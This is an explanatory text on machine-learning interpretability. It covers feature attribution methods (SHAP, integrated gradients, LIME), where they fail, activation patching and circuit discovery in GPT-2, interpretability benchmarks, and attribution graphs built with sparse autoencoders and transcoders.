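Suppose one fraud model flags a payment if it is large AND foreign, and another flags it if it is large OR foreign. Both flag a large foreign payment. If 1 stands for large or foreign and 0 for small or domestic, this payment is the input (1, 1). The baseline is a small domestic payment, (0, 0).

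The two variables can be revealed in only two orders, and a Shapley value averages a variable's effect over both. Under AND, revealing that the payment is large raises the output from 0 to 1 only if it comes second, so its average effect is 0.5. Under OR, it raises the output from 0 to 1 only if it comes first, so the average is also 0.5. The other variable gets the same score by symmetry.

Integrated gradients needs functions with slopes, so we write AND as x₁ × x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁ × x₂, which give the right answers for all four kinds of payment. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal α. The slope of AND with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope of OR with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 1 − α, which also averages 0.5.

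So both methods give each variable a score of 0.5 under either rule, yet the rules treat other payments differently. The OR model would have flagged a small foreign payment from this customer, while the AND model would have let it through. Someone who had only the scores couldn't tell whether such a payment would be flagged.

Two cruder methods do separate the rules. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each variable under AND and 0 under OR. LIME also gives different answers if it uses all four kinds of payment and halves the weight of a copy for each variable that differs from the original:

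| Method | Score of each variable under AND | Score of each variable under OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, with these weights | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |

The last two methods focus on what happens close to the actual payment, where the rules differ. The drawback is that their scores don't add up to the change of 1 being explained.

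A different baseline would also distinguish AND from OR. Measured against a small foreign payment, (0, 1), size scores 1 under AND and 0 under OR. Baselines matter as much for images, where a common choice is a black picture. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with that baseline any black pixel scores zero, even if the classifier recognises black cats by their colour.

### Maps that survive scrambling

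People often judge attributions, particularly saliency maps, by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading this can be in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block, from the output back to the input. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change drastically when the learned weights are replaced.

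Scrambling the network changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which works from the last layers of an image network. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps for the scrambled network as for the trained one. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. The formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so some of the picture shows through whatever the slopes are.

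In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They also compared these relevance maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a model, and found the two strikingly similar.

These tests can rule a method out for a given purpose, but passing them doesn't show that a map is faithful. The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. Its earlier failure may be partly due to the use of photographs with a single prominent object, where almost any map will trace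 the same outline.

More recent work has applied similar checks to tables of data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of predictions made from a person's exact age with explanations of predictions made from an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but in some conditions up to 94% had a large change in their SHAP scores with no change of class. The ranking of the variables by SHAP score barely changed. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than the age bands did. A lender could put some trust in the order of the SHAP scores here, but much less in their size.

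### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same prediction, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusal.

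The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on seven variables from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in broadly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. Agreement on photographs depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.001 between two methods that scored single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

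Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The bank's linear model shows how:

| Input variable | Gradient | Share of the gap from the first reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Debt ratio | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Years employed | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The gradient ranks the debt ratio first, while SHAP and integrated gradients rank missed payments first. The signs for employment also differ. The gradient is −0.1 because an extra year in work lowers anyone's risk. SHAP and integrated gradients give 0.2 because this applicant has worked two years fewer than the reference applicant, which raises her risk. Every number in the table is correct. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on the COMPAS data. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input, but methods from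 different pairs disagreed strongly.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, generalise this defence. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: how to represent an absent variable, which baseline to use, which path to follow from it, which altered inputs to try, and how to pass credit back through a network. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct until someone has fixed these choices. When two methods measure the same kind of influence, *GRANITE* (2026) attributes any remaining disagreement to how they fill in missing variables or divide the effects of interactions. It then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

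Other disagreements reflect real differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. It reports that SHAP's three most important variables differed in at least one place in 76.8% of the pairs. Repeating SHAP on one model gave identical scores, so the differences came from the models. This counts in SHAP's favour, since two models can reach the same decision using different variables.

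But people who use these methods rarely know what each one measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. The choice of method can change the explanation an applicant receives. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audits a credit-risk system in which SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten variables, but their agreement on the order was too weak to distinguish from chance. LIME's top variable, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The system passed only the top four variables to the language model that wrote its explanations, so an explanation based on one method could lead with a reason that the other would have left out.

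### What the scores cannot reveal

Refused loan applicants often want to know what would happen if they changed something. Scores that add up to the right total are a bad guide to this, even with a single variable. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with an income of $40,000 a 50% chance of approval, compared with 20% at a baseline income of $20,000. Completeness requires income to score 0.3, the difference between the two. The chance of approval might rise steadily with income and still be rising at $40,000, or it might peak at 70% for an income of $30,000 and be falling by $40,000. Earning a little more would help the applicant in the first case and hurt her in the second, but the score is the same in both.

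Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose someone uses a variable's score to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the person accepts each hypothesis when it is true, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. The theorem is that

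specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. It covers every method that is complete and also *linear*, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.

The theorem also assumes that the variable can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under test with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks of moderate size but not of linear models. The proof generalises the income example by showing that, whatever the model does near the input, one can change its behaviour further away to produce any chosen score.

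Trained networks might not be as bad as the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and took 20 examples from each. They checked whether the scores showed which way to change a variable and whether a small change would affect the prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but nothing indicated in advance when they would. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The image test was harsh because it measured the effects of single pixels, which few people want to know.

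The proposed remedy is to change the variable and rerun the model. For ten variables, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to more methods, including those that escape the earlier theorem. It considers someone who knows which family a model belongs to and has seen its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the right one, measured by how well the set can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, and gradients are uninformative for smooth functions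 in general. The explanation may rule out many models, but those that remain can still behave in almost any way on other inputs.

SHAP becomes informative if a decision tree is known to be shallow, and gradients become informative if the function is known to have gentle slopes and little curvature. A developer can also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances the explanations are meaningless, and that it is hard to see how current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong, because their standard concerns the whole model and a person may need only a narrow fact about one decision.

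### Narrower questions, better answered

Defenders of attribution can point out that SHAP and integrated gradients show exactly how a stated rule divides the gap between a prediction and a stated baseline among the inputs. This is useful when the output is itself a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and a customer wants to know what makes up the difference from a standard one.

The scores can also show that a model uses a variable it shouldn't. Integrated gradients gives zero to any variable that the function ignores, as does SHAP when it fills in missing variables independently of the known ones. A score that is reliably different from zero therefore proves that the variable affects the output for some inputs. But positive and negative effects can cancel, so a variable that the model uses can also score zero. Attribution is therefore good for finding suspicious variables like "Posting"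 but bad for showing that a model doesn't use race or postcode. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend it for deciding what to investigate first, debugging and initial audits.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always shows whether a model's output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in one variable, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients can get this wrong.

Stating the question precisely removes some of the failures. If the fraud department wants to know whether a small foreign payment would have gone through, it should use that payment as the baseline, and the AND and OR models then get different scores. The European Court of Justice has suggested this kind of comparison, in which companies show how far different data would have changed a result. A lender can do this by running the model twice. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the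 choices behind published attributions.

Scoring groups of variables instead of single variables can also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single variables fail even on some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that group scores can succeed. The fraud rules can be told apart by one extra number, the effect of changing both variables minus the sum of their separate effects. Starting from a small domestic payment, this number is 1 under AND and −1 under OR.

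Another fix is to train the model to handle missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Its training inputs constantly included a symbol marking a position that held no information. Replacing a word with that symbol therefore produces a familiar kind of input, whereas a black photograph or a customer with impossible records may be unlike anything in the training data. The researcher still has to choose a baseline, but the model's output for it is less likely to be an accident of unfamiliar input.

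### Why a score does not name a step

Even a perfect set of scores would leave open which part of the model's logic produced the prediction. The AND and OR models have different rules and can receive the same scores. The opposite problem is that one function can come from different computations. A program could work out x₁ × x₂ with a single multiplication, or it could calculate

[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²] / 2

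which always gives the same answer. The second program has three squares that an engineer could remove one at a time, and the first has none. Implementation invariance requires both programs to receive the same scores. LIME and Kernel SHAP can't distinguish them either, because they use only the model's outputs.

Sundararajan and his co-authors regard this as a virtue because they think the credit given to an applicant's income shouldn't depend on chance. Several settings of a network's weights may compute the same function, and training may happen to end at any of them. Their view is reasonable for dividing credit among inputs, but it means the scores can't show the steps between the inputs and the prediction.

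Some methods depend on the network's internal arrangement. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation start with the output and pass credit back through each layer, so they may give inputs different scores in two networks that compute the same function. The final scores still apply to the inputs and don't describe what any layer did. Researchers can also stop partway and score the network's internal parts, then use those scores to choose which parts to test by intervention.

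The bank's linear model was an exception because only one term used missed payments, so a score for that input was also a score for that term. In a neural network, thousands of neurons may use the same variable, and each may combine it with many other variables.

Attribution can therefore settle only part of the uncertainty about the lender's network, which seemed to refuse everyone with an income below $30,000. If the network uses postcode and employer instead of income, integrated gradients will give income a score of zero and attribute its decisions to the other two variables. If the network does use income, the score will be the same whether a few neurons or thousands compare it with the $30,000 threshold. Researchers have to change the neurons themselves to find out how many are involved.

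## Finding the responsible parts of a network by changing them

To find out which neurons in the lender's network compare income with $30,000, a researcher can run the same application again, overwrite some neurons' activations partway through, and let the later layers recompute to see whether the decision changes. Researchers call this an intervention. Unlike scores for inputs, it tests parts of the network directly.

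### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation means removing a part. The later layers still need a number from it, though, so the researcher has to supply one.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 7, and the next layer subtracts 6 from it, which leaves values between −1 and 1. After zero ablation, the subtraction gives −6, a value that never occurred in training. The output may then change because the network is malfunctioning, even if the neuron carried no information relevant to the prediction. *Mean ablation* sets the activation to its average over many inputs, here about 6, which removes whatever varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. *Resampling* uses the activation from a run on another input, often a random one, so the part only takes values that it actually produces. The combination of activations may still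 be unnatural, because one part now reflects a different input from the rest.

*Activation patching* also takes its replacement value from another input, but the researcher chooses that input to differ from the first in a particular way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that this choice largely determines which question the experiment answers. If the researcher replaces a name with a random one, for example, the experiment shows how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which isn't the same as how it produces the right name.

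### One patching experiment, step by step

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and have separate weights. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one head helps the model correctly complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. The researcher measures the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

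1. Run the model on this clean sentence and save every activation. The gap is 4.
2. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", and run the model again. The gap is −2.
3. Run the altered sentence once more, but overwrite the head's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after the head recomputes as usual. The gap is now 2.5.
4. Divide the change by the total difference between the two sentences: (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%.

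The head therefore recovers 75% of the difference. This doesn't mean that the head has 75% of the responsibility and the other parts share the remaining 25%. An earlier head that supplies this one with information might also recover 75%, because patching the earlier head also restores everything downstream of it.

The researcher can also do the reverse and insert the head's altered activation into the clean run. Suppose this lowers the gap only from 4 to 3, which is 17% of the difference between the two runs. That is a change of 1, whereas restoring the head changed the gap by 4.5. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between these changes, 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, an interaction effect. It measures how much the head's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model.

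The AND and OR rules from the fraud example show how this happens. If either of two parts is enough to produce an answer (OR), restoring one of them restores the answer, but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. If the answer needs both parts (AND), restoring one does nothing and corrupting one destroys the answer. A researcher who only restores parts, or only corrupts them, can therefore miss some that matter.

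Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both experiments. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered sentence only swapped the two names. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the altered sentence had three unrelated names, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. They also proved that the interaction shrinks as the two inputs' activations get closer, which is a good reason to keep the sentences as similar as possible.

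### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what is left. Mueller and colleagues define its faithfulness as

faithfulness = [gap(circuit) − gap(nothing)] / [gap(whole model) − gap(nothing)]

where "nothing" is the model with every part ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the same average gap as the whole model.

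The best-known circuit is for the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in GPT-2 small, which prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. Starting from the output, they patched the connections from each head to find those that directly affected the gap, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and carries out a short algorithm:

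1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Others use this to direct the model's attention away from "John".
3. Heads called name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Two other heads make the model less likely to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The whole model's average gap was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, which left out the two opposing heads and some backup heads, came within 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better, even though it omits parts that affect the answer.

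Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same parts. For every set K of parts in the circuit C, this difference should be small:

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

where F is the average gap and M is the whole model. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough, and a researcher finds only the first. That circuit is perfectly faithful. If K is the whole of the first mechanism, however, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still works through the second.

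The name circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they searched for the K that produced the largest difference, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. They also checked *minimality*, which requires every part to affect the result in some setting. Each head accounted for at least 1% of the gap.

The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the circuit gave a reason to look for them.

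### Parts that take over

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all the name movers at once, but the gap fell by only 5%. Other heads, which don't normally copy the name, had started copying it. The team called these heads backup name movers and guessed that they result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

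Because of self-repair, a part of a network can produce an output that would have been the same without it. Philosophers illustrate the difference between producing an outcome and being necessary for it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, show that ordinary patching handles such cases badly. When they patched the name movers, the gap fell by only 0.14, whereas patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. Ranking by these numbers would put the backups above the name movers, which normally perform the task. The researchers then held selected later parts at their values from the ordinary run so that those parts could not compensate. Averaged over many choices of parts to hold, the scores were 1.16 for the name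 movers and 0.60 for the backups.

With that averaging, nobody has to know beforehand which parts are backups, but it doesn't always help. When *Slaying the Hydra* used the idea to search for circuits, holding all eligible later parts fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their tasks but worse in other respects.

Effects also don't add up over large groups of heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small reduced the gap by less than ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads evidently pushed the model towards the wrong name.

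### The same circuit under different tests

A circuit's score also depends on the ablation method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) retested the 26-head circuit and measured a faithfulness of 0.96 with mean ablation but 0.64 with resampling. A claim that a circuit "explains 96% of the behaviour" therefore means little without the ablation method.

A worse problem, which averages can hide, is that a circuit may not reproduce the model's errors. The whole model occasionally picks the wrong name, and an explanation of the model should cover those cases too. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit and three automatically discovered ones matched the model's choice on at least 97.3% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have matched about half of the errors. When the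 model was wrong, the 26-head circuit usually picked the right name, so it doesn't account for most of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues recovered many of the errors by adding heads at particular word positions. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new set of sentences, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The missing parts could therefore be found, but a search aimed at average performance had left them out. The rarity of errors only partly explains this omission. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 answered 38% of the examples used for the search incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80% of its right choices and only 54% of its wrong ones.

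### Estimating thousands of interventions at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part and every prompt. That is practical for 144 heads, but networks have many more neurons than heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models that are small by current standards, and each has between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in its MLP blocks.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

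effect ≈ (clean activation − altered activation) × slope of the gap with respect to the activation

If an activation is 3 on the clean input and 1 on the altered one, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is the difference times the slope, which is 1. Two ordinary runs give all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives all the slopes. Estimating the effects of more parts therefore doesn't require more runs or backward passes.

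The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the two activations. If the gap has levelled off at the point where the researcher measures the slope, an important part gets a score near zero, just as an important input can under the plain gradient. The remedy in both cases is to average the slope over several points. EAP-IG, the recommended default in the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), does this between the altered and clean inputs.

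Slower methods remove connections and measure the effect. ACDC works back from the output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the original accuracy in the four larger models tested, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to be faithful. EAP-IG is useful for narrowing down the candidates, but any short list of connections it produces needs to be checked with real interventions.

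A third group of methods trains a mask, a set of adjustable numbers that determine how much of each part to keep. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that draws a random size limit at each training step, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. One training run gives a ranking of the parts, from which researchers can take a circuit of any size.

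### Testing an algorithm as well as its location

A circuit can identify the right parts of a network without showing what they compute. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it requires matching changes to a proposed algorithm and to the network to have matching effects.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate interchange interventions with the sum 17 + 25. The algorithm that the network is hypothesized to use adds the units, carries a 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a researcher inserts that 0 into the first sum in place of the 1, the algorithm gives 32. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. The hypothesis passes the test if the network also outputs 32. The share of such pairs on which the two outputs match is called interchange intervention accuracy.

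This test is harder to pass than a faithfulness test, in which a circuit scores well if it preserves the right answer. Here the network has to give a particular wrong answer, which few rival hypotheses would predict. On multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues found strong evidence that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position.

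The test still depends on someone proposing a good algorithm and finding where the network stores the algorithm's variables. The method that did best at finding them is trained to pick directions in the activations that make the test succeed, so it needs checking on fresh examples. The benchmark also leaves out every example the model gets wrong, so high accuracy does not mean the algorithm explains the model's errors. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which the description of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a stated error.

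### Scores on shared benchmarks

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks. Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods on choosing names, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice and school science questions. The largest model it includes has 8 billion parameters.

MIB calculates faithfulness for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarises the results in two ways. CPR is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and 0 is best. These are some CMD scores from MIB and from a 2025 competition based on it, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

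| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG with unstable connections removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not run |

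The last method discards connections whose estimated effect is positive in some samples of the data and negative in others, and improves how it selects from the rest. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, possibly because it takes so much computation that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it misses interactions between them.

A CMD score near zero can overstate success, because half of the score comes from circuits that contain more than half of the network's connections, and circuits that large explain little. Arora and colleagues and *Slaying the Hydra* both make this criticism, and each proposes measures that give small circuits more weight.

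CPR is also flawed because faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the parts working against the right answer can have a larger gap than the whole model, which raises its CPR. Matryoshka attribution leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its circuits are very good at producing the right answer, but they don't behave exactly like the original model, since a circuit that did would score 1.

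*Slaying the Hydra* compared its own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka attribution using 1 − CMD, which penalises overshooting. Summed over 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. Matryoshka attribution was better at preserving the answer with small circuits, so the better method depends on whether the aim is a compact mechanism that succeeds at the task or an accurate account of the model.

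JuntaLearner tests groups of parts together to capture interactions. But on a separate set of 15 combinations, its default version was only slightly better than exact patching of single heads at measuring what the model loses without the circuit (0.65 against 0.64, where 1 is best). It had a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, where it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching.

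### Five criteria for an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that no single number is enough, and their survey proposes five criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a noticeable effect |
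| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between random seeds or rewordings |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's output |

The measures of causal validity are simple ratios:

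necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts / performance of the whole model)

sufficiency = performance of the parts alone / performance of the whole model

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours

By these formulas, the circuit for choosing names has a sufficiency of 0.87. Its name movers normally supply the answer, yet their necessity is only 0.05, so a researcher can't rule out a part for low necessity without also looking for backups. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the result for a random set of the same number of parts. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

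A particular weakness is that the parts found for a task may not be specific to it. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, because the circuits largely consisted of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific, but few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

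Barez and colleagues accept that their measures are not the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five criteria may require too much computation for large models. They also distinguish circuits for a whole task from circuits for a single prompt. Most of the methods above average their scores over many examples, which reduces noise but can hide what was unusual about one prediction. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires a circuit for that prompt, and researchers have only recently adapted EAP-IG to find one.

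## Tracing one answer step by step through a language model

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for a single prompt, which concepts inside a language model influenced which others and, in the end, the next word. It is the closest existing attempt to name the steps behind one output. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the best-known version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

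### Several concepts in one neuron

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so the simplest diagram, with one box per neuron, would be hard to interpret. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Even two activations can represent three concepts. For example, concept A could set the activations to (1, 0), concept B to (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C to (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's two numbers, adding the products and treating a negative total as zero. When only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which counts as zero. The layer can tell the three concepts apart even though they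 all use the first activation.

The arrangement works less well when concepts occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give only 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most sentences.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a fixed direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones to rebuild the original list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

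This shows which concepts are present at one point in a network, but not how the next MLP turns them into others. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features, so it can take the MLP's place. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

rebuilt output of the MLP at layer ℓ = Σ D(k→ℓ) × a(k)

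The sum runs over all layers k up to ℓ, a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which those features write to layer ℓ. Networks often repeat a concept through several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent all the repetitions with one feature. On one test prompt, this shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

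### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in seven steps:

1. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's version. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record the shares in which each attention head blended the positions, along with the divisors used in the rescaling steps. Treat both as constants.
3. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP's output and add the difference back as another constant, called an error node.
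4. Calculate the influence of every active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the nodes and connections that matter least.
6. Group similar features and label the groups.
7. Change the groups in the original model and compare the effects with what the graph predicts.

After step 3, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The constants would make the outputs match with any transcoder, so the match is no evidence that this transcoder is good. If the transcoder always returned zero, the outputs would still match, but the error nodes would contain the whole computation.

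Because step 2 freezes the constants, each influence is the source's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming influences. A feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.2 from an error node, for a total of 2.5. This breakdown is as exact as the one for the bank's linear model, but it holds only for this prompt and while attention stays frozen.

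A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so pruning has to be severe. The researchers ignore the signs of the influences on each node and convert them into shares that add up to one. They multiply the shares along each path to the output, then add up the paths. If the output gets 60% of its input from a feature, and that feature gets half of its own from the word "Dallas", this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 30%. With the shares in a matrix A, the influences over paths of every length are

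B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. One graph shrank to 55 nodes. A gentler setting left 236 nodes and raised the share of the important inputs that the graph accounted for from 70% to 87%.

People do the grouping by hand. For example, three features may respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they belong together if only the initial D matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods and found none adequate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

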